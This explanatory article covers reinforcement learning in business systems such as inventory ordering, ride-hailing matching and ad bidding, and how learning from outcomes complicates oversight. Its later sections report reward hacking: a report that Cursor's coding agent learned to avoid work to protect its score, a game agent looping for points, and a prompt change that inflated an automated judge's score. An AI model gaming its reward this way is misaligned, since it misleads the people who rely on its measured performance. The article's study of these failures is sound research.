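# Reinforcement learning in live business systems: how learning from outcomes creates oversight problems

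## How does reinforcement learning differ from a predictive model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software chooses actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its later choices to raise that score. Companies now use it to decide how much stock to order, which driver should collect a passenger, or whether to send a phone notification. A predictive model, the more familiar tool in those businesses, estimates something unknown, such as next week's sales or the chance that a customer clicks on an advertisement, and leaves the decision to a person or a fixed rule. Both may run on the same kind of neural network, but a supervisor can usually check a forecast against the true figure eventually, while there is no such figure for judging an action such as a 20 percent discount.

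### One warehouse, two designs

Under the predictive design, a warehouse that sells kettles uses a model to forecast demand from past sales, the season and planned promotions, and a buyer or a formula then turns the forecast into an order. Engineers call this predict-then-optimize. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a large part of the ordering for its Tmall shopping site this way before switching to reinforcement learning.

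The formula need not be elaborate. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, compared a learned ordering system at Amazon with several simpler rules. One of them brings total stock, including deliveries on their way, up to the level that demand will stay below with probability

$$\frac{p-c}{p-c+c(1-\gamma)}$$

where $p$ is the selling price, $c$ the purchase cost, and $\gamma$ a number slightly below one that marks down money received a week later. For a kettle that costs \$20 and sells for \$30, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, the ratio is 0.98. The warehouse should hold enough to run out in only one week in fifty, since an unsold kettle can sell the following week and the delay costs about 20 cents. An auditor can take this design apart: the forecast has a measurable error, and the formula fits on one line.

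Under the reinforcement learning design, the software outputs the order itself. A forecast may still go in, as it does at Alibaba, but only as one input among many, and the firm scores the system on what the orders bring about. The *state* is the information on hand when a decision falls due: stock on the shelves, deliveries on their way, the price, the date, recent sales. The *action* is the order. The *policy* is the rule by which the system picks an action in each state, and the *reward* is the number it receives after acting and learns to increase over time. In the Amazon work the reward for one product in week $t$ is cash in less cash out,

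$$R_t = p_t \min(D_t, I_t) - c_t a_t$$

where $D_t$ is demand, $I_t$ the stock available that week and $a_t$ the number ordered. The minimum is there because a warehouse cannot sell more than it holds.

Suppose that in week one the warehouse holds 100 kettles, customers want 80, and the system orders 150 more for delivery in week three. The reward for week one is 30 × 80 − 20 × 150, or minus \$600. Judged by that week alone, the order was a mistake; the sales that justify it come later. The objective therefore adds up rewards over time:

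$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the largest total reward, averaged over all the ways demand and deliveries might turn out. Each later week's reward is multiplied by one more factor of $\gamma$, which is called *discounting*. At 0.99 per week, a dollar earned a year from now counts as 59 cents. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, interpret $1/(1-\gamma)$ as roughly the number of steps a discounted system looks ahead, here 100 weeks. Designers choose $\gamma$, and their choices vary widely. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports 0.99 per day for a system that set prices on Tmall and 0.5 per day for one that promoted new products on Taobao, another Alibaba site. By the same formula, the second system looks about two days ahead,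 so costs that arrive much later barely affect its total.

The *true objective* is what the firm wants, including avoiding losses that the reward also leaves out, such as when a customer finds no kettle in stock and shops elsewhere from then on. Alibaba does not use profit as its reward, partly because nobody can directly observe how many sales it missed while an item was out of stock. Its reward instead combines the percentage of days that end out of stock with the average time a unit sits in the warehouse. In one set of tests, people chose to count one percentage point of out-of-stock days as roughly equal to two days of warehouse time.

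A *value function* estimates the total future reward to expect from a given situation. Having twenty kettles in stock with 150 due next week has a higher value than having twenty with none due. A common variant, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, so the system can compare possible orders without waiting months to see the results of each. These estimates start out poor, and a system that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out that another was better. *Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn what they yield. Sutton's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* describes reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error, "with only delayed evaluative feedback".

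### When one decision stands alone

In some problems, an action doesn't affect what happens later. For example, a website might pick one of three banners to show each visitor. The visitor either clicks or doesn't, and the choice of banner doesn't affect who visits next. Researchers call this a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machine, and Gazi and colleagues define it as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step. The sum in the objective reduces to one term, the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a]$ of each action in the present state, so there are no later rewards to discount. The website still needs trial and error, because it learns nothing about a banner it never shows.

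Data can help show whether a real problem is of this kind. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a check that Facebook built into its reinforcement learning platform. The software fits a model to logged decisions and measures which features of the state respond to the action and which help predict the next state or the reward. If no feature helps predict the next state, the decisions do not form a sequence. If no feature both responds to the action and helps predict the reward, the problem reduces to a bandit, and estimating each action's return is enough.

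Sometimes a firm can get by with prediction plus arithmetic, and the warehouse comes surprisingly close to that. An order does change future stock, so the decisions form a sequence. But stock follows by addition and subtraction, and Madeka and colleagues assume that the uncertain quantities (demand, prices, costs, delivery times) do not respond to the orders. One historical record of those quantities then serves to score any ordering policy: replay the weeks and work out what the policy would have earned. For $N$ products drawn independently, $T$ weeks, and a finite set $\Theta$ of candidate policies, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the replayed score of every candidate lies within

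$$(R^{\max}-R^{\min})\,T\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\Theta|/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its true average reward, where $R^{\max}$ and $R^{\min}$ bound the reward in any one week. The number of candidates enters only through a logarithm, so a retailer with a large catalogue can compare a great many policies on the same records. In reinforcement learning at large, even with only two actions to choose from, the data needed can grow as fast as $2^T$.

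This result depends on the assumption that orders do not affect demand. If customers who find an empty shelf stop coming back, that assumption fails, and the replay will overrate policies that run out of stock too often. Rawat likewise considers supervised learning, which trains predictive models on known answers, sufficient as long as actions do not affect the process that generates the data. Firms have a practical reason to use predictive models when they can. Alibaba's earlier reinforcement learning models needed a dedicated team of algorithm scientists, while engineers with one or two scientists could maintain its predict-then-optimize models.

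### What becomes harder to check

A predictive model learns from correct answers, while a reinforcement learning system learns from the results of its own actions. *Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, a set of lecture slides from Marmara University, calls the first kind of feedback instructive. It gives the correct answer, which is the same whatever the model did. Evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action taken. Rawat describes a 2015 pilot in which China Lodging Group, a budget hotel chain, let a learning system set the target for the average discount at five Shanghai hotels. When a room sells at 20 percent off, the payment doesn't show whether the guest would have booked at 10 percent off. Training error is also less informative than it is for a predictive model. Many reinforcement learning systems train on targets that they compute from their own value estimates, so the targets move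 as the model changes, and a low error is poor evidence that the decisions are good. Gauci and colleagues use this error mainly to check that training is stable.

Results also arrive late, so someone has to decide which action to credit for them. At Facebook, the reward for a single decision can take hours or days to appear. In the warehouse, an empty shelf in week two results from a failure to place an order earlier. Alibaba attributes to each order the excess stock that accumulates between its arrival and the next order's arrival. The hotel system credited each discount with all the revenue from then until the night of the stay. Both methods are approximations. If a delivery arrives just before an unexpected slump, for example, Alibaba's method attributes the resulting excess stock to that order.

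Sales records also omit the demand that goes unmet when stock runs out. After week one the kettle warehouse has 20 units left and no delivery due until week three. If customers want 90 in week two, the sales record shows 20. A buyer who takes 20 for the true demand will order too little next time, and the next record can then understate demand again. Amazon's researchers estimate the missing sales from page views. If 700 people looked at the kettle after it sold out, and one view in ten normally leads to a purchase, they add 70 to the 20. Alibaba extrapolates from the time of day at which the product ran out. When a week ends with kettles still on the shelf, the record shows the full demand, and a retailer can compute what a different order would have earned. Logs of discounts, notifications and driver assignments never allow this, because they contain only the outcome of the action taken.

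Actions also shape later data. When Lyft's matching system sends a driver across town, it changes which drivers are nearby for the next request. A system that learns from such results is learning partly from its own past behaviour. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) identifies three things that together determine what such a system does next: its current parameters, its stored data and its environment. Because each affects the others, engineers struggle to trace a failure or a success to one cause.

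Last, exploration in a live business affects real people. About one time in ten, the hotel system chose its discount target at random, within ten percentage points of the discount that looked best. Some guests therefore found fewer cheap rooms than the chain's best estimate called for. Gazi and colleagues note that software that deals with people is limited in how much it can experiment, because it might harm or burden them and because they can leave. Someone who gets too many badly timed prompts from a health app, for example, can delete it. Not every firm needs to experiment live. Alibaba trains its ordering policy by replaying past demand through a simple model of the warehouse, so trial orders move no real stock. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, also train ordering policies only on historical information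 that a firm would have in practice. Both groups can do this largely because, as explained above, orders are assumed not to affect demand.

### Frozen, retrained or still learning

"Reinforcement learning in production" can refer to three arrangements with different risks. One is a *frozen policy*, which does not change after release until people replace it. For example, OpenAI used reinforcement learning in training its 2022 InstructGPT language models, but the models did not keep learning after release. A supervisor can test the same policy that customers will use, although conditions may change after the test.

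With *periodic retraining*, the firm periodically replaces the policy with one trained on newer data. Alibaba aims to do this every month and a half, using data from the latest 90 days. The policy does not change between replacements, but a test of the policy used in March is weak evidence about how its replacement will behave in May.

*Online learning* updates the policy continually from live results, as the hotel system did after each completed day of stay. Researchers also use "online" for software that generates its own experience in a simulator, without customers, but here it refers only to learning from live results. Because the policy keeps changing after release, tests done before release cannot cover its later versions.

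The line between the last two arrangements is blurry. Facebook's notification policy retrained every day on the results of its own decisions. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) report in *Position* that Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, takes an hour and a half to two hours to get from a release to new data. They argue that deployed systems with a usable reward signal should keep learning, but they grant that retraining is also a form of learning. For them, the difference is whether people outside the system or the system itself decides when to update. That is probably a better dividing line for oversight than speed, because a person who has to start each update can also decline to.

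### A difference of degree

How much supervision a system needs depends less on whether it is called "reinforcement learning" than on whether its output triggers action without a person in between, and whether the results of that action return as training data. Amazon's ordering policy is called reinforcement learning, but where its orders don't affect demand, it learns from historical data much as a forecasting model does. A frozen policy does not learn from its own results until people retrain it.

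Plenty of predictive models meet both conditions. In the predictive version of the kettle warehouse, the forecast sets the order, the order limits sales, and those sales feed into the next forecast. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's actions shape the data it later learns from, and it exists even if nobody calls the forecaster a learning agent. The Center for Human-Compatible AI extends its proposals for documenting reinforcement learning to implicit systems of this kind. Its example is a news recommender tuned for clicks, which may lead editors to write more sensational headlines and so change the articles available to recommend. Facebook's notification filter was in a similar position before it used reinforcement learning. The older system combined a prediction of how likely a person was to click with other predictions to decide which notifications to send, and people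 could click only on the notifications they received.

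## Where do businesses use reinforcement learning, and what is it allowed to decide?

Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, assigns drivers to passengers without a person approving each match, and its software learns from the results within seconds. The part that learns only estimates what a driver's time is worth in each part of a city at each hour, and a conventional program uses those estimates to choose the matches. Most of the business deployments that companies have publicly described divide the work in a similar way, with Alibaba's ordering system as the main exception.

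### Lyft's driver matching

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), nearly all of them current or former Lyft employees, explain the system in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*. Sending the nearest free driver to each passenger as requests come in can make total pickup time longer than necessary. For example, driver A is three minutes from the first passenger and driver B is two minutes away, so B gets the trip. A minute later a second passenger appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. The two pickups now take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes in total. Sending A to the first passenger and B to the second would have taken 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

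Lyft therefore collects requests for a few seconds and matches the whole batch at once. It solves

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{i,j}\,a_{i,j}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is 1 if passenger $i$ gets driver $j$ and 0 otherwise, and nobody can have more than one partner. The weight $w_{i,j}$ is a score for how good that match would be. Mathematicians have had efficient methods for this kind of problem since the 1950s, so the hard part is choosing the weights. Most of Lyft's earlier improvements came from choosing better weights or changing which pairs the program considered. The new system learns the weights from live results.

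It does this with a value function. For a driver who is free at a given place and time, $V(s)$ estimates average earnings over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn \$300 and another earns \$150, the estimate is \$225. Each time a driver takes a trip, the system adjusts the estimate for the place the driver left:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d}V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

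Here $r$ is the fare, $s'$ is where and when the trip ends, and $d$ is the trip's duration, so later earnings are discounted more after longer trips. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much a single trip can change the estimate.

Suppose $V(s)$ is \$200, and a driver takes a 40-minute trip for \$45 to a place where a free driver can expect to earn \$220. Discounting over 40 minutes reduces the \$220 to \$215.60. Adding the fare gives \$260.60, which is \$60.60 above the current estimate. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the system raises the estimate by a tenth of that difference, to \$206.06. Every four seconds, the system also treats each idle driver as having made a very short trip with no fare, which lowers the estimate by a fraction of a cent. With these numbers, ten drivers idling for an hour where the trip began would roughly cancel out the increase from that trip.

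The term in brackets is also the weight for the match, apart from an adjustment for the chance that someone cancels. Suppose two drivers are equally close to the \$45 passenger, one in an area worth \$200 and the other in an area worth \$170. The fare and destination are the same for both, so their weights are 60.60 and 90.60, and the matching program will tend to send the second driver, who has less to gain by staying put. If the trip instead ended somewhere quiet, where later earnings come to only \$120 after discounting, the first driver's weight would be 45 + 120 − 200, or −35. In the simplified problem above, the program would do better to leave that pair unmatched for the round. So although the learner only estimates earnings, it can affect how long a passenger bound for a quiet suburb waits.

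Deep neural networks can estimate such values in fine detail, and other researchers had already used them for ride-hailing. Lyft decided against one because, according to Azagirre and colleagues, the approach is "not transparent enough to be used in real time" in such a critical component. Lyft instead calculates $V(s)$ as a weighted sum of simpler factors, such as map squares, times of day and vehicle types, using weights fixed in advance. People can plot the result on a map and compare it with what they know about a city. In San Francisco, only the downtown area has high values at night, while on a weekday morning commuting spreads high values across much of the Bay Area. In Miami, values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand went up and drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels a few days later.

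In 2021 Lyft switched the system on and off across whole cities and compared the periods. With the system on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent (for example, from 10 in every 100 to about 9). Passenger cancellations fell by 3 percent, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1 percent. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than \$30 million a year, and outsiders cannot check that figure. In late 2021 it began using the system everywhere it offers rides.

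The project took almost two years. An early version left out some details of how the marketplace works and recommended a significant number of poor matches. The system learns from any change in its surroundings, so it could also have had unintended effects on other parts of Lyft. Many teams therefore had to agree before launch. Azagirre and colleagues wrote in 2023 that online learning was still rare in critical operations, and that people find it hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself.

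### DiDi's version

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, began using a very similar design at about the same time. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a table with one value for each location. A conventional matching program runs every two seconds, and a separate process updates the table every ten seconds. Like Lyft's system, DiDi's counts fares as the reward and learns online.

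The main difference in the learning is that DiDi updates its values before it knows whether a trip will take place. Reporting the outcome of every order back to the learner in real time would have been too demanding, so a separate model predicts the probability $p$ that the trip goes ahead:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(p\,(r+\gamma V(s')) + (1-p)\,\gamma V(s) - V(s)\right)$$

With the numbers from the Lyft example, a discount factor of 0.98 and an 80 percent chance that the trip goes ahead, the estimate rises from \$200 to about \$204.77 instead of \$206.06. The learner now depends on the model that forecasts cancellations. If those forecasts are too optimistic for some neighbourhood, the values there will be too high.

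DiDi also controls how much the learned values count. Its match scores combine the fare, the change in location value and a penalty for things like a long pickup. The table starts at zero, so the values are unreliable early in the day. In the settings DiDi tuned in a simulator for one large city, location value had 57 percent of the weight it shares with the fare at the start of the day and 99 percent at the end.

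DiDi had previously used a neural network trained on past trips, but found it hard to query one fast enough in live operation. Both companies ended up with simple value functions, Lyft for transparency and DiDi largely for speed. DiDi's engineers also designed a second learner to discard matches likely to end in cancellation. According to Rawat, DiDi did not deploy it at large scale because the live system had no simple way to look up the company's overall performance in real time.

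In a two-week test in five cities, DiDi alternated between the new system and its standard method every three hours. Driver income rose by 1.3 percent on average, weighted by the number of calls. The best result was a 2.0 percent rise in a large city, but income fell by 0.7 percent in one small city, and the share of requests that led to a completed trip fell in both small cities. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that sending the nearest driver already works well where drivers and passengers are sparse. DiDi made the system its main dispatcher in one major city outside China in late December 2021. It later estimated a gain of 5.3 percent there but did not name the performance measure.

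### Alibaba's stock orders

DeepStock, the Alibaba ordering system from the previous section, gives the learner more to decide. A neural network sets the order quantity for each product. Xie and colleagues use two ideas from traditional inventory management to make those quantities more sensible.

One is the *base-stock* rule, which tops total stock up to a target, like the formula in the previous section. Here the network chooses the target:

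$$\text{order} = \max\{\text{target} - \text{stock on hand and on its way},\ 0\}$$

If the kettle warehouse has 20 kettles on the shelf and 150 on their way, a target of 220 leads to an order for 50, while a target of 150 leads to no order. A target of 220 is easier for a planner to judge than an order for 50 on its own, because the planner can compare the target with expected sales.

The other idea ties the target to demand. Alibaba starts with four measures of demand (past sales and forecasts, each over a short and a long period) and a constant. The network chooses a multiplier for each of the five, and the target is the sum of the results. One network can therefore handle both a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000, because the demand figures reflect the difference in scale. Alibaba's earlier reinforcement learning system needed a separate model for each group of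 similar products.

These rules steer the network without strictly limiting it. The network receives the stock level as an input, so it could in principle learn to raise its target by one for every extra unit in the warehouse, which would undo the subtraction. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the rules leave every ordering policy possible and only make sensible ones easier to learn. A firm that wants a guaranteed ceiling on orders would still need a separate limit.

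Even so, they made a large difference in Alibaba's tests on past data. When the same learning method ran without them, the share of days that products were out of stock was 10 percentage points higher, and the average unit stayed in the warehouse six days longer. Both versions had ten rounds of tuning, each taking about a day. The gap might have been smaller with unlimited tuning time.

Alibaba first tried the system in July 2024, on a tenth of its imported products. Relative to the other imported products, the share of days they were out of stock fell by 0.83 percentage points and their time in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days. But Alibaba had picked products with a lot of room for improvement, so the trial is weak evidence of how the system would perform across the whole range. In April 2025 it extended the system to all imported products and 87 percent of domestic ones, and compared the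 results with a simulation of what the old methods would have ordered. Warehouse time was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no clear difference in how often products ran out. Alibaba estimated that this saved about 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs.

By October 2025 the system managed orders for all the products that Alibaba sells through Tmall, which amount to more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. This excludes stock that independent merchants manage themselves. Like Amazon, the Chinese retailer JD.com has described using deep learning to manage inventory.

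Alibaba uses networks with as many as billions of parameters, while Lyft considered any deep network too opaque for its purpose. The pace of the decisions may explain part of the difference. Alibaba typically reviews a product's stock every four or seven days, so people have time to notice a strange target, and its policy changes only when retrained. Lyft's values change every few seconds and immediately affect the next batch of matches.

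### Two older examples: Meta and YouTube

Meta set stricter limits than Lyft on what it would put into live use. Advertisers on its platforms can set a budget and let Meta's software bid for advertising space. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to adjust Meta's existing bidding rule. Such a rule might raise bids when a campaign has spent only 30 percent of its budget after 40 percent of the chances to show its advertisement have passed. The learner could change how strongly the rule reacts to such a gap, but not the form of the rule.

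To collect data, Meta added small random changes to live bids. It trained neural networks on the recorded results, used them to find better settings for the rule, and then discarded the networks. Only the new settings went live, and they stayed fixed, which makes this a frozen policy. Korenkevych and colleagues explain that at Meta's scale even a slightly worse policy can lose millions of dollars within hours, and that advertisers want bidding software they can understand. Rawat reports that the random changes alone reduced performance by about half a percent during data collection. In two later live tests, each covering about 50 billion ad displays, the new settings improved Meta's performance measure by 0.17 and 0.16 percent.

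Rawat's survey also covers YouTube's recommender, which Google researchers described in 2019. The learner chose a short list of candidates from a catalogue of millions of videos. Other systems also supplied candidates, and a separate model ranked them all to decide what people saw. The learner trained on records of what earlier recommenders had shown, which were biased because videos those systems chose often appeared far more often in the records. To correct for this, YouTube weighted each record by the probability that the new policy would choose the video, divided by the estimated probability that the old one did. If the old policy chose a video 10 percent of the time and the new one would choose it 2 percent of the time, each record of that video gets a weight of one fifth.

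With this correction, videos outside the historically most popular ranks appeared among the candidates nearly three times as often. A further change, which accounted for YouTube showing several videos at once, increased viewing time by 0.85 percent. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the same correction to whole sequences of recommendations, again using only recorded data.

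### What trading firms say

Trading also seems suited to reinforcement learning. A fund that wants to sell a million shares has to spread the sale over time, and each trade can move the price that the next one gets. The CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a reason to use the method for executing trades, and makes a similar argument about rebalancing portfolios. There is very little public evidence on how many firms use it for either purpose.

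*AI in Trading* (February 2026), a review by the industry-led Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), draws on discussions with people at FMSB's member firms. They most often mentioned AI that supplies an input, such as a price forecast or an estimate of how easily a security will sell, to conventional software that does the trading. Some firms also use AI in the trading logic itself, for example to decide which exchange should receive an order. FMSB reports no fully autonomous AI in current trading and says that limits on prices, order sizes and positions operate outside the AI.

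The review discusses reinforcement learning through two illustrative scenarios, which FMSB wrote to discuss risks, not to report on real systems. In the trade execution scenario, a currency dealer uses reinforcement learning to decide how and when to trade and to adjust the prices it offers clients. In the market making scenario, two dealers that continuously offer to buy and sell corporate bonds use learning systems to set their prices. FMSB treats autonomous strategies for choosing investments as a longer-term possibility.

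The review usefully describes common practice, but it cannot show how widespread reinforcement learning is. FMSB's members also have a stake in how regulators see the subject, and the review concludes that there is currently no clear need for separate rules on AI.

Surveys of traders have more numbers but use broader categories. McAughtry reports in *GT Survey* that 80 percent of respondents use AI in some way. Machine learning was the most common type, at 31 percent, but that category includes ordinary forecasting models. The TRADE (2026), a trade magazine that surveys investment firms about trading algorithms, describes a decisive shift towards "more adaptive and intelligent execution tools". An algorithm can be adaptive without learning, for example by following a fixed rule to trade more slowly when fewer shares are changing hands.

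Rawat found no confirmed live use in finance, only tests on historical data. The main example is a 2006 study that trained trading policies on a year and a half of detailed Nasdaq order records. But Rawat's survey leaves most research on trading and portfolios to other reviews, and trading firms have good reason to keep successful methods secret, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody in finance uses reinforcement learning. In one public case, the Nasdaq exchange introduced an order type with a waiting time that a reinforcement learning system adjusts.

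### How narrow is the learner's job?

Rawat concludes that companies confine reinforcement learning to a narrow part of a decision and keep the controller, ranking model or optimiser that surrounds it. Lyft, DiDi, Meta and YouTube all fit this description. Rawat's survey also covers several smaller or more specialised cases:

| Case | What the learner sets | What surrounds it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
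| Facebook notifications | Whether to send each notification | A controller that keeps the share sent close to the old system's | More activity and meaningful interactions |
| Hotel discounts, 2015 | A target for the average discount | An optimiser that divides rooms among booking channels | 11.8% more revenue per available room at five hotels |
| Cooling in two buildings, 2022 | Target settings and on-off switches | Existing controllers, which take over if no option looks safe | 9% and 13% less energy |
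| YouTube video compression, 2022 | One compression setting per frame | The rest of the video encoder | 4% less data on part of live traffic |
| Tmall prices, from 2018 | The price of each product | In one version, a range based on past prices | Positive profit per visitor in a clearance sale where manual pricing made losses |

The last case fits less well, because the price is the whole decision. DeepStock is a bigger problem for the claim. Rawat's own survey calls it the clearest public case of a learned policy "running an entire replenishment operation". Its network outputs a few numbers for each product and warehouse, and the order is calculated from them. The published account describes no separate optimiser that then weighs up the order, as Lyft's matching program weighs up the learned values.

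Most of these systems are therefore narrow in the kind of action that the learner can take. DeepStock can order stock, but it cannot change prices or choose suppliers. The effects of such narrow actions can still be large. DeepStock's orders determine what is available across an entire retail platform, and Lyft's value estimates influence every match in every city where it operates. A supervisor who looked only at the learner's output would underestimate the effects of both systems.

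The claim also depends on which cases are included. Rawat leaves out robotics and includes language models only as an example of training before release. A coding agent such as Cursor's, which can take a far wider range of actions than a bidding rule, therefore does not count against the claim. Almost all the confirmed cases come from a few very large companies, which mostly report their own results. Xie and colleagues note that their account of DeepStock, like those from Amazon and JD.com, omits many details for confidentiality.

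Companies also have little reason to publish failures. If a firm gave a learner control of a whole decision, lost money and switched it off, researchers would probably never hear about it. Narrow systems are easier to compare with what they replaced, so they are easier to approve and to write about. The public record may therefore make reinforcement learning look more successful and more tightly confined than it is.

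## How do rewards go wrong in live operation?

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes the Tab code-suggestion tool, described two failures in the live learning of its coding agent, Composer. In both, Composer had learned to protect its score by avoiding work. The learning algorithm worked correctly each time, and the problem was what the reward counted.

### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward misspecification* is a gap between the reward and the true objective. Nearly every business reward has one, because firms score what they can measure. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the reward while failing the true objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) shows how the first leads to the second in a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish, so its score is a misspecified reward when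 the objective is to win. A learning agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

Researchers call a reward that stands in for the true objective a *proxy*. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward to expect from policy $\pi$, and $J_T(\pi)$ for what the same policy achieves on the true objective. In the strict sense, a change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is reward hacking if

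$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_T(\pi') < J_T(\pi)$$

Suppose the kettle warehouse's reward counts only cash, and a new policy of holding less stock raises the reward by \$60 a week. If the emptier shelves also drive away two customers a week, each worth \$50 in later profit, the policy loses \$40 a week overall (60 − 100), but the weekly accounts would show only the \$60 gain.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward hackable if switching between two policies available to the system can raise the reward while making the true objective worse. Their example is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, but a reward for the attic alone ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. They prove that if the system may mix its actions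 at random in any proportion, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does or gives every policy the same score. Other unhackable rewards are possible when the list of policies is finite, which is one argument for giving a learner only a few policies to choose from.

Almost every real reward fails that test, so failing it is little help in predicting what will happen. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, a hackable reward may still produce a beneficial policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition that is easier to apply. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true objective are correlated, and counts it as hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true objective worse off than under that policy. For a firm, the natural base policy is whatever the learner replaces.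 A system that has declined since last month but still beats the one it replaced counts as hacking under the strict inequality but not under Laidlaw's definition.

Some flaws are harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. Wahi also reports a production case just outside the strict definition, in which an automatic change to a language model's instructions raised its pass rate on one measure from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying vocabulary that the automated judge scored highly. The model's precision at finding defects stayed the same. Nothing got worse, but a manager who read the score would have believed that the model had improved.

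### Why more optimisation can widen the gap

People usually choose a proxy because it is a fair guide to the real goal, at least at first. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars joining a busy highway. The aim was short journeys, and the reward was high average speed, which normally goes with them. Policies with small neural networks merged the joining cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with larger networks scored higher by stopping joining cars on the ramp, so that the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

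Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. With five of the rewards, true performance fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly, so the earlier trend gave little warning. True performance did not fall with the other four. For example, rewarding a player for surviving an aircraft game with as few shots as possible also raised the game score, because planes that lived longer passed more checkpoints.

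In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that the true objective first rose and then fell as training raised a proxy reward in 19.3 percent of their experiments, which used small artificial worlds with randomly generated rewards. That figure doesn't indicate how often this happens in business, but their explanation applies there too. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a many-sided solid, and each reward defines a direction of improvement. As long as the directions for the proxy and the true objective are less than 90 degrees apart, the first steps usually improve both. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true objective. An ordering system might reach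 such a face once it has cleared out unwanted stock, because any further savings have to come from cutting stock that customers want.

With language models, researchers can plot the whole curve. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one large model play the human judge and trained smaller models to imitate its choices. These smaller models served as the proxy. When a system produced many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the large model's score followed

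$$d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, quality peaks at a distance of 5 and is back where it started at 10. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline. Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the damage.

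Gao and colleagues also work out what would happen if the proxy were true quality plus well-behaved random noise. If the noise varied as much as true quality, half of every apparent gain would be real. Quality would improve less than the proxy score, but it would never fall. A fall therefore points to another cause, such as systematic errors in the proxy that the optimisation has exploited.

How far it is safe to go depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain is at most roughly

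$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Diverging further than $\log(pM)$ gains nothing and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. When $p$ is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 11 percent. The law fitted their experiments closely, but it assumes that the comparisons were chosen without any knowledge of which answers are good. A company that gathers new reactions to each new version violates that assumption.

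A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can guarantee an improvement on the true objective, though the penalty must be heavier when the proxy tracks that objective less well. They get better results by penalising changes in the situations the policy brings about than by penalising changes in its actions alone. Gao's experiments used the more usual penalty on actions, which helped no more than stopping training early.

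### Cursor's five-hour loop

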